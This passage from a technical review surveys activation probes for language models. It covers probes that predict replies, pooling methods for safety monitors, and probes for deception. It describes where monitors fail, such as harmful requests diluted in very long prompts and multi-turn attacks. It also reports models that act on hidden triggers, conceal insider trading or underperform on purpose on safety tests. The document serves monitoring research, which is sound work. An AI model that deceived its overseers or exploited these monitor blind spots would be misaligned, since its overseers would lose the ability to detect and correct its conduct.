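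If a model can reconstruct its place in the task at each step, it doesn't need to represent the whole list at the start. The state before the reply begins may therefore determine the first item while containing little about the fourth. This would explain why probes of that state predict only a short way ahead.

### Length, choice and correctness before the reply

Broad properties of a reply might be easier to predict than its words. Dong, Zhou and colleagues (2025), in *Emergent Response Planning in LLM*, tested six of them in models with 7 or 8 billion parameters. They read the state that produces the first reply token, which in chat models is the last template token, and trained small nonlinear probes to predict:

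- how many tokens the reply would contain
- how many steps the model would take to solve a mathematics problem
- which animal it would introduce into a story
- which option it would choose in a multiple-choice question after a short explanation
- whether its answer to a hard question would be correct
- whether its agreement or disagreement with a statement would match the facts

The researchers excluded replies that revealed the property at the start, such as stories with the animal in the first two words. In chat models, predicted lengths and step counts correlated strongly with the actual ones. The other probes did clearly better than chance. Performance dropped on a second dataset for the same task but generally stayed above chance. Within each family of models, probes did better on larger models. The dataset also included states from replies cut off a few tokens before the key word, so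 some scores may partly reflect positions within the reply.

Length and number of steps were most readable in the middle layers, and the animal and the chosen option in later ones. Correctness was about equally readable from the first few layers onward. A model can hardly have worked out a hard medical question that early. So although Dong and colleagues describe these results as planning, the correctness probe, like others at the end of a prompt, may only detect which kinds of question the model tends to get wrong.

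When asked to estimate the length of their own replies, the models did far worse than the probe, and the base models' estimates had almost no correlation with the actual length. This suggests that a probe can extract information the model can't report. The comparison doesn't show where that information comes from, because a model that is bad at estimating token counts would fail even if the length were obvious from the question.

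In *LARFT*, Zhang, Du and colleagues (2026) trained models to follow length instructions, such as a limit of 100 words, by rewarding replies of the right length and teaching the models to count the words in their own text. They then used the hidden state at each layer of Qwen2.5-7B to predict the length of the whole reply, and compared predictions from before and after generation.

At the first generated token, predictions of the reply's length were useless in the lowest layers and improved sharply around layer 10. At the last generated token, they were already accurate at layer 2. This is expected because a transformer has information about each token's position, and the last token's position largely determines the reply's length. That position reflects text already generated, so accurate prediction there doesn't require the model to have planned the length.

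The specially trained model gave the best predictions at the first token. The researchers attribute this to better planning, but if the prompts in this test stated a target length, as the training prompts did, a probe could simply have read the target. Training brought the model's replies much closer to their target lengths, reducing the average deviation on one benchmark from 31% to 11%, so a probe that read only the requested length would also have become more accurate.

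Teaching the models to count words without rewarding replies of the right length barely changed how well they followed length instructions. But it made later reward training more effective, by about 4 points on average across four models. So information about length can help a model control its reply, but a model that has this information doesn't necessarily use it.

### What the prompt alone determines

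Anyone could predict, without access to the model, that "Why are oceans important to the global ecosystem?" usually gets several paragraphs and that a request for a sick note gets a short letter or a short refusal. A probe that estimates reply length may have learned the same regularities from the hidden state, which carries plenty of information about the prompt's topic and form.

Dong and colleagues had the models always pick the most probable token, so each prompt led to exactly one reply, and every property of that reply was a function of the prompt. Since different prompts almost never share a hidden state, every property of the reply was also a function of the state, whether or not the model had planned anything.

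A fair test would therefore subtract what the text reveals:

> gain from the hidden state = accuracy of a probe on the state − accuracy of the best classifier on the prompt's text

Dong and colleagues report no text-only classifier, so this difference is unknown for their six properties. The baselines in the other experiments are narrower, since neither uses the whole prompt. Counts of word pairs gave 20% accuracy where Pal and colleagues reached 48%, and word frequencies fully matched Ma and Rui's probes at a distance of eight tokens. For the rhymes, a natural comparison would be a classifier given only the last word of the first line, which already narrows the possible rhymes to a short list.

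Xu and colleagues' probes predicted reasoning length well on the digit-counting task and on a task about sums. In both tasks, the reasoning goes through the input item by item, so a longer list means longer reasoning. The probes predicted poorly on a third task, where the length of the reasoning depended on the path between two points in a network and not on the size of the input. So the prompt's length seems to explain most of the apparent planning in these results.

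Even crude text baselines can be strong. In the test of the Jacobian lens on silently followed hints, a classifier based on word frequencies performed nearly as well as the lens. A stronger text classifier would presumably have come even closer. The best possible text classifier would be another language model, or even the same one, and the hidden state would then add little.

A probe that predicts the reply better from the hidden state than from the text alone doesn't settle whether the state represents an assessment of the input or a prediction of the reply. The state might encode how difficult a question is for the model, which helps to predict an error but isn't a plan to make one. Hanna and Ameisen argue that researchers should call something a plan only if changing it changes the reply. When a model writes 0, 2, 4, 6, its output is easy to predict many tokens ahead, and no plan is needed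 to explain this.

They applied this standard to the animal task, in which the prompt gives the first sentence of a story and asks for a second that introduces a new animal. Their probes predicted the animal about as well as Dong and colleagues' probes had, with F1 scores of 0.6 to 0.7 for Llama-3-8B on a choice among four animals. They then replaced the state at the prompt's last token, in every layer, with the state from a prompt that had led to a different animal.

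If the choice of animal depended on the patched state, the story should have contained the other animal. This happened in less than 10% of cases in every model tested, and in most cases the original animal didn't change. The patch did determine the first word of the reply, which was always the one from the other prompt. The rest of the original prompt was still available through attention, so the models could choose a suitable animal when they reached that point in the story. A tendency towards one animal may exist at the last token, but it has little influence once the surrounding text favors another.

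## Monitoring for harm and deceptive intent: which positions to read

The hidden state at the end of a prompt can have little influence on the later parts of a reply, so a monitor that reads only that state may provide little information about what the model will write. A monitor could read many other positions in the exchange, and the best choice depends on how long the text is, where the evidence appears, and whether the monitor is meant to detect a dangerous request or something the model itself is doing.

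### How a monitor turns many states into one score

An activation monitor is a probe that runs while a model is in use. It takes the hidden states that one layer already computes at every token, turns them into a single score, and flags the exchange if the score is above a threshold.

The main attraction of activation probes is that they need little computation. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, built a monitor for Llama-3.3-70B that needs about 16,000 arithmetic operations per token. Having the same model read the conversation again and classify it takes about 140 billion per token.

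If w is the probe's weight vector and hₜ is the state at token t, that token's score is sₜ = w · hₜ. A text of T tokens has T scores, and there are several common ways to pool them:

> last token: s_T
>
> mean: (s₁ + s₂ + … + s_T) / T
>
> maximum: the largest of s₁, …, s_T
>
> rolling window: the largest average of any k neighboring scores
>
> attention: Σₜ aₜ sₜ, where aₜ = exp(q · hₜ) / Σⱼ exp(q · hⱼ)

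In attention pooling, training also finds the vector q, which determines how much weight each token gets.

Suppose a user writes "Please forge it today" and the four tokens score −1, 5, 1 and −2. A blacksmith writes "My forge went cold", and the four tokens score −1, 6, −3 and −1. Suppose the attention weights are 0.1, 0.5, 0.3 and 0.1 for the first message and 0.1, 0.2, 0.4 and 0.3 for the second.

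| Pooling method | "Please forge it today" | "My forge went cold" |
|---|---|---|
| Last token | −2 | −1 |
| Mean | 0.75 | 0.25 |
| Maximum | 5 | 6 |
| Rolling window of two tokens | 3 | 2.5 |
| Attention | 2.5 | −0.4 |

Scoring by the last token or the maximum ranks the blacksmith as more suspicious than the forger, so any threshold that flags the forger also flags the blacksmith. The mean and the rolling window rank the forger higher by a small margin, and attention does so by a large one. With other numbers, a different method would do best.

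Even good monitors make too many mistakes to be used alone. At a threshold that flagged 1% of ordinary conversations, McKenzie and colleagues' best probe caught 43% of the conversations it was meant to detect. If 100,000 conversations included 100 of these, the probe would flag 43 of them and about 1,000 ordinary ones. Developers therefore tend to use probes as a first filter. Kramár, Engels and colleagues (2026), in *Building Production-Ready Probes For Gemini*, describe research that informed the probes Google DeepMind has deployed in its Gemini models. In their tests, combining a probe with a language model that checked about 8% of prompts led to fewer errors than using either alone, although the margins of error were wide.

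### Long inputs

Kramár and colleagues built probes to detect requests for help with cyberattacks. They trained most of their probes on short prompts and also tested them on much longer ones, made by placing a request before, after or between large amounts of code. The harmless long prompts averaged more than 900,000 tokens. The table shows error rates for Gemini 2.5 Flash.

| Probe | Missed attacks, short prompts | Missed attacks, long prompts | False alarms, long prompts |
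|---|---|---|---|
| Mean | 13.7% | 99.1% | 0.5% |
| Attention | 10.0% | 87.9% | 0.0% |
| Attention probe, pooled by maximum | 8.4% | 0.0% | 44.0% |
| Attention within a rolling window | 8.6% | 3.0% | 1.2% |
| Attention, trained on long prompts too | 9.4% | 1.3% | 1.2% |

On short prompts, the methods differ by only a few points. On long prompts, the mean misses nearly all harmful requests. A request of 100 tokens makes up about 0.01% of a prompt with 900,000 other tokens, so it barely moves the average. Attention only partly solves this. Even if each token of the request gets 1,000 times the weight of an ordinary token, the whole request gets only 10% of the total weight.

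The maximum has the opposite problem, because every additional token is another chance for an accidental high score. If each harmless token had an independent one-in-a-million chance of this, a harmless prompt of 900,000 tokens would set off a false alarm more than half the time. A rolling window reduces both problems, because it needs several high scores close together and text outside the window can't dilute them. Training on long prompts also works, but it cost Kramár and colleagues 22 times as much.

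Their comparison doesn't include a last-token probe. Such a probe reads one state however long the prompt is, so in principle length shouldn't affect it. But it depends on the model carrying its verdict to the end of the prompt. Truth probes and the experiments on sentiment at commas suggest that the verdict may stay at the position where the model computed it.

Most of these probes also do worse on conversations that turn malicious over several turns than on short prompts. The mean probe missed 63% of these attacks, and the rolling-window attention probe missed 26%. The attention probe with max pooling missed only 3%, but it raised false alarms on 70% of harmless multi-turn conversations about cybersecurity. A monitor can instead score a conversation in pieces. *Monitoring Activations for Real-Time Detection of Cyber Misuse* (2026) scores chunks of the user's requests and of the model's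 help separately. In one example, its main probe detected all eight harmful chunks, while a simpler probe missed four later ones in which the model was helping. Those chunks may have looked harmless without the request that led to them, but one example isn't enough to tell.

### Spread-out and local evidence

For shorter texts, the best method seems to depend mostly on where in the text the evidence is. McKenzie and colleagues looked for high-stakes conversations, where the model's output could have serious consequences, such as requests for medical or investment advice. They trained probes on messages written by GPT-4o and tested them on six other collections, including real chats and medical notes. Attention pooling averaged an AUROC of 0.916, averaging across tokens did only slightly worse, and the last-token probe did poorly throughout.

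Their explanation is that the stakes often depend on the whole conversation. Taking the maximum worked well on one set of medical dialogues, perhaps because single words revealed the stakes there, but single words can also mislead. The attention probe rated a message about collecting a food delivery through "emergency exit doors" as high-stakes, but not after the researchers removed the word "emergency".

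*Probing and Steering for Safety-Relevant Behaviours in Large Language Models* (Bajwa and Poesio, 2026) compared pooling methods on several tasks in one model, Llama-3.1-8B. For high-stakes conversations, the last-token probes again did worst, but here the mean slightly beat attention. The best mean probe had an AUROC of 0.774 on real chats, compared with 0.755 for attention and 0.687 for the better of two last-token probes.

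The order reversed for sycophancy, which here means agreeing with a user's false claim. In a typical example, a user says that Bishkek is in Germany, and the reply is either "I believe the city of Bishkek is in Germany" or the same sentence with "Kyrgyzstan". On similar exchanges about arithmetic, a last-token probe did best, with an AUROC of 0.879, and the mean probes did worst. The two kinds of reply are identical until the final words, so averaging mixes one informative token with many uninformative ones. The attention probe also did well because it can learn which tokens to weight most, and in one example it gave the deciding token 38% of the weight.

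Reading the last token also worked best in *What Do Compliance Detectors Read?* (2026), an audit of compliance detectors in 20 domains. None of its texts was longer than 512 tokens.

| What the detector reads | Average AUROC |
|---|---|
| Last token | 0.952 |
| Mean over the reply | 0.932 |
| Maximum | 0.885 |
| Mean over all tokens | 0.853 |

Leaving the prompt out of the mean removes most of its disadvantage relative to the last token, so a comparison between the two can depend on which tokens are averaged.

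Averaging can also bring out qualities that belong to a whole message. A sparse autoencoder normally works on the state at a single token. Anthropic's *Circuits Updates* (2026) describes one that works on the average state over a turn of a conversation, in a model with 7 billion parameters. In one example, the model wrongly said that the highest number below 100 without a 9 is 95. The strongest features at single tokens concerned digits and arithmetic, while the strongest turn-averaged feature concerned wrong answers to number puzzles.

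A language model judge preferred turn-averaged features to single-token ones as descriptions of a turn 77% of the time. But when it had to pick the right turn out of ten, it succeeded 74% of the time with turn-averaged features and 95% with single-token ones, which often contain specific words from the turn. So turn-averaged features seem better for describing the kind of exchange, and single-token features for details.

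### The position and the data used in training

Some comparisons of positions also change whether the probe is used at the position it was trained on, so they don't isolate the effect of position. Sadeghi and Becker (2026), in *Do Probing and Steering Favor the Same Directions Within and Across Language Models?*, tested probes for truth and sentiment in three models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. They computed a direction from the states at the last token of each text. For truth, applying that direction at the last token gave an AUROC between 0.957 and 0.969. When they applied it to every token of the answer and took the maximum, the AUROC fell by 0.05 to 0.10.

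The probe was never trained on states from the earlier tokens, so this doesn't show that those tokens lack the information. Savcisens and Eliassi-Rad found a much larger drop when they trained a truth probe on full stops and applied it to every word. For the mean, Sadeghi and Becker computed a new direction from averaged states, which makes the comparison fairer. The mean was slightly worse than the last token for truth and slightly better for sentiment, although the sentiment differences could be chance. Sentiment appears throughout a review, so averaging loses little of it.

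A mismatch of this kind can't fully explain the weak last-token results on high-stakes conversations, since McKenzie and colleagues trained that probe at the last token. But they trained it on single messages and tested it partly on conversations with several turns, where the last token may follow a very different kind of text.

The amount of training data also matters. An attention probe has to learn how much weight to give each position as well as what to detect. McKenzie and colleagues found that the mean worked best with little data and that attention needed more data to outperform it.

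Developers might catch a model deceiving them only a few times, so examples of deception may be very scarce. Tyagi and Heimersheim (2026), in *Activation Probes Are Reliable With a Handful of Positive Examples*, trained probes for dishonesty on one to ten dishonest replies from Llama-3.3-70B. Adding 340 honest replies, instead of using equal numbers of honest and dishonest ones, raised the AUROC of the better probes by 0.055 on average. With 50 or more dishonest replies, the gain almost vanished. Examples of normal behavior are easy to collect, so this helps in practice, but the next case of deception may not resemble the few known ones.

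### Intention, role or false statement

A probe for deceptive intent needs training examples labeled as deceptive, and the labels can refer to quite different things.

In 2024, researchers at Anthropic tested probes on "sleeper agents", models they had trained to behave well until a trigger appeared in the prompt, such as a statement that the year was 2024. They built a probe from the difference between "yes" and "no" answers to questions like "Are you doing something dangerous?" The probe was applied at the last template token, just before the reply, and predicted with an AUROC above 0.99 whether the model was about to misbehave.

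This result is impressive because the probe's training examples contained neither the trigger nor the bad behavior. However, the trigger almost always led to misbehavior, so the test can't show whether the probe detects a plan to misbehave or recognition of the trigger. Training a model to switch between two modes may also make the difference between them unusually easy to read.

In 2025, Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues at Apollo Research trained a probe to detect deception in an ordinary model, Llama-3.3-70B. According to Bajwa and Poesio, who reuse the design, each training example has a system prompt that describes the assistant as either honest or deceptive. The user asks for a fact, and the assistant's reply begins to state a true one but breaks off, as in "The planet Pluto was reclassified as". The probe reads only the tokens of this partial reply and averages their scores. The reply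 is the same under both prompts, so its wording can't distinguish the honest examples from the deceptive ones.

Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues wrote that the difference "should represent the model's 'intent' to complete the fact deceptively". It may, but the model has not yet generated anything false at this point, and the label is based only on the character that the system prompt assigned. Attention can carry information from the system prompt to the states at the reply, so the probe may instead detect that the model is playing a deceptive character.

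Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues also tested their probes on more realistic cases, in which a model concealed insider trading or deliberately did badly on a safety test. According to *Do Linear Probes Generalize Better in Persona Coordinates?* (2026), the probes performed strongly in several settings, but the group stressed that such probes were not yet robust enough to be the only defense.

Other data sets for training and testing deception probes define the deceptive case differently:

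| Data set | What differs between honest and deceptive cases | What a high score could reflect |
|---|---|---|
| Instructed pairs | the system prompt's description of the assistant | the role, or an intention to end the sentence falsely |
| AI Liar | facts about the situation in the system prompt | a conflict between the reply and those facts |
| Roleplaying | the reply of a character who has a reason to lie | a false statement made in character |
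| MASK | whether the reply contradicts the model's answer to a neutral question | a statement the model doesn't believe, or the pressure to make it |

Bajwa and Poesio trained probes on instructed pairs and tested them on AI Liar and Roleplaying. Four of their five probes had an AUROC above 0.95 on AI Liar, but the best reached only 0.706 on Roleplaying. In AI Liar, as in the training data, the replies are identical and only the system prompt differs, so a probe that responds to the system prompt would do well there and poorly on Roleplaying. Model size may also explain the low Roleplaying scores, since Goldowsky-Dill and colleagues' probe for the 70-billion-parameter Llama had an AUROC of 0.964 on that dataset.

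*From Deceptive Outputs to Deceptive Mechanisms* (2026) proposes a way to distinguish an instruction to deceive from a strategy that the model works out for itself. The model plays an automated trader and receives one of three system prompts, while the user's message stays the same. The shortest prompt gives only this role. The middle prompt adds the goal of preserving the gains from a trade and explains that compliance staff will reverse the trade if the report names a non-public source. The longest also states the deceptive tactic. A probe that responds only to the longest prompt may be detecting the instruction. A response to the middle prompt would be better evidence that the model has derived the tactic, although the probe could still be reacting to the mention of compliance.

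The labels in MASK are closer to the everyday sense of a lie. Tyagi and Heimersheim used only questions that the model had answered correctly when asked neutrally, then trained on replies in which it gave a different answer under pressure. This separates dishonesty from ignorance. *Telling FIBS* (2026) applies the same idea to deception that nobody could identify from the transcript. It keeps a multiple-choice question only if the model gives the same answer ten times out of ten, then adds a hint that makes the model switch. It labels the new answer deceptive if it contradicts the earlier belief, and excludes replies that mention the hint's "answer key".

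*Telling FIBS* reports that probes can detect deception that the model doesn't put into words. However, the deception label assumes that the hint didn't persuade the model, because a model that believes the hint isn't lying when it follows it.

It is also unclear whether a model represents all kinds of deception the same way. *One Probe Won't Catch Them All* (2026) argues for probes aimed at particular kinds. Its training prompts cover 16 of them, including white lies, bluffs, evasion and forgery, with separate control prompts for behavior that isn't deceptive. *Asymmetries in Spontaneous and Instructed Deception* (2026) tests whether probes transfer between deception that a prompt asks for and deception that arises without such a request. It also finds that being able to detect deception doesn't always mean being able to control it, so a direction may be good for detecting deception without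 being part of what causes it.

### Dangerous requests and coming actions

A monitor for dangerous requests and a monitor for the model's own conduct should often give different results. If a user asks for a forged sick note and the model refuses, the request is suspicious, but the model has done nothing wrong. If a programmer asks for a harmless script and the model secretly adds a security flaw, only the model's conduct is suspicious.

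A request monitor depends on the assessment account. Its labels should describe the request regardless of the reply, and it should read positions where the model represents harm separately from refusal. In some models, the last instruction token is better for this than the last template token. The training data should also include harmful requests that the model accepted and harmless ones that it refused. Otherwise, a probe can do well just by detecting that the model is about to refuse. Kramár and colleagues' probes are request monitors that read only the input.

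A monitor for a model's conduct can use the model's plan, and it has little other evidence before the reply begins. The plan may be very clear at the last template token if the action is the next word. In *Relative Representations Enable Portable White-Box Monitoring Across Language Models*, Bakker and Louizos (2026) gave six models multiple-choice questions and probed the final position of the prompt, just before the answer. Probes for the option the model was about to choose had an AUROC between 0.995 and 1, compared with 0.855 to 0.992 for probes for the *correct* option on the same sets of questions.

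The next-token account predicts the first result, since the model is about to write its choice. The second is harder to interpret. If a model usually answers correctly, its choice usually matches the correct answer, so a probe for the correct answer could do well by detecting the model's choice.

For safety, Bakker and Louizos averaged the states over the tokens of the reply instead of relying on the state before it. They trained probes on these averages to predict whether another model would label the exchange unsafe, with an AUROC of 0.965 on one set of prompts and 0.886 on another. This method detects a harmful reply once the model has written it, so it can't prevent the first harmful words, but a developer could run such a probe while the reply is still in progress. On mathematics problems, an average over the first 128 generated tokens predicted whether the solution would be correct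 with an AUROC of 0.779.

Forecasting a model's conduct before it replies gives an earlier warning than reading the reply, but the forecast is less certain because it rests on less evidence. The difference is largest for models that reason in writing, because their reasoning can overturn an initial tendency to refuse or comply. A system that monitors the conduct of these models therefore has good reason to keep reading after the last template token.

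### Making the verdict the next token

Developers can avoid some of the uncertainty about the final position by adding a question after the conversation, such as "Was the assistant being deceptive? Answer YES or NO." At the new final position, the next token is the verdict, and the monitor can compare the probabilities of the two answers. Using a separate copy of the conversation keeps the user from seeing the question.

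The one-word prompt for text embeddings works similarly. With such a question, the final-position state should contain a judgment even if the next-token account is correct.

McKenzie and colleagues compared their probes with the same models' own classifications of the conversations. For Llama-3.3-70B, the AUROC was 0.916 for the probe and 0.929 for the model's own classifications. For Llama-3.1-8B, the probe was slightly ahead, at 0.887 against 0.877. Asking the larger model therefore worked slightly better than probing it, but took far more computation. Asking at the end of the original conversation would let the model reuse the states it has already computed, but McKenzie and colleagues didn't test how well this works.

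A probe can also read a model's hidden states on a prompt that sets a task. In *Measuring Concept Content in Text from LLM Activations*, Hazenoot, Ren and Zohrehvand (2026) had four models classify whether sentences from company reports and news were about environmental, social or governance matters. They compared each model's answer to a yes-or-no question with a probe on its hidden states when the sentence was placed in a statement that directed the model towards the topic. The probe scored higher in all twelve comparisons. For Llama-3.1-8B on environmental sentences, the probe was 94.5% accurate and the model's own answers were 86.4% accurate.

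The probe learned from a thousand or more labeled sentences, while the model answered without any training on the task, so some of the probe's gain may come from learning how the human annotators assigned labels. The best pooling method again varied by topic. The most accurate probe read the last token for environmental matters and used max pooling for social and governance matters.

An added question makes the final position easier to interpret but changes what the monitor measures. The model may form its judgment only after reading the question, in which case the judgment played no part in its original reply. This is a weakness if the monitor is supposed to reveal what the model intended when it replied, but not if it only needs to detect whether the conversation is dangerous. A deceptive model might also answer "NO", so there is reason to probe the hidden states as well as read the answer.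 *Telling FIBS* takes its probe scores from a follow-up that the researchers write into the transcript.

Bajwa and Poesio tested how the answer to an added question depends on the earlier states. They steered only the states at the transcript's tokens, without changing the text or the question, and measured the probability of "YES" minus that of "NO" at the final position. On real chats, steering towards high stakes by the average gap between the two classes moved this difference 72% of the way from its low-stakes value to its high-stakes value. A later answer can therefore depend on states at earlier positions, as the assessment account requires. But they steered every transcript token in five layers at once, so the experiment doesn't show that the model had stored a verdict at any particular token.

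When the steered model instead wrote its own replies, another model's ratings of those replies hardly changed in most tests. In the role-playing dialogues, strong steering towards deception moved the yes-or-no answer about 35% of the way towards its value for deceptive dialogues, but the rated deceptiveness of the model's own replies stayed within 1.3 points of its starting value of 6.7 on a ten-point scale. A direction that changes how a model judges someone else's dialogue may therefore be weak evidence of how the model itself will behave.
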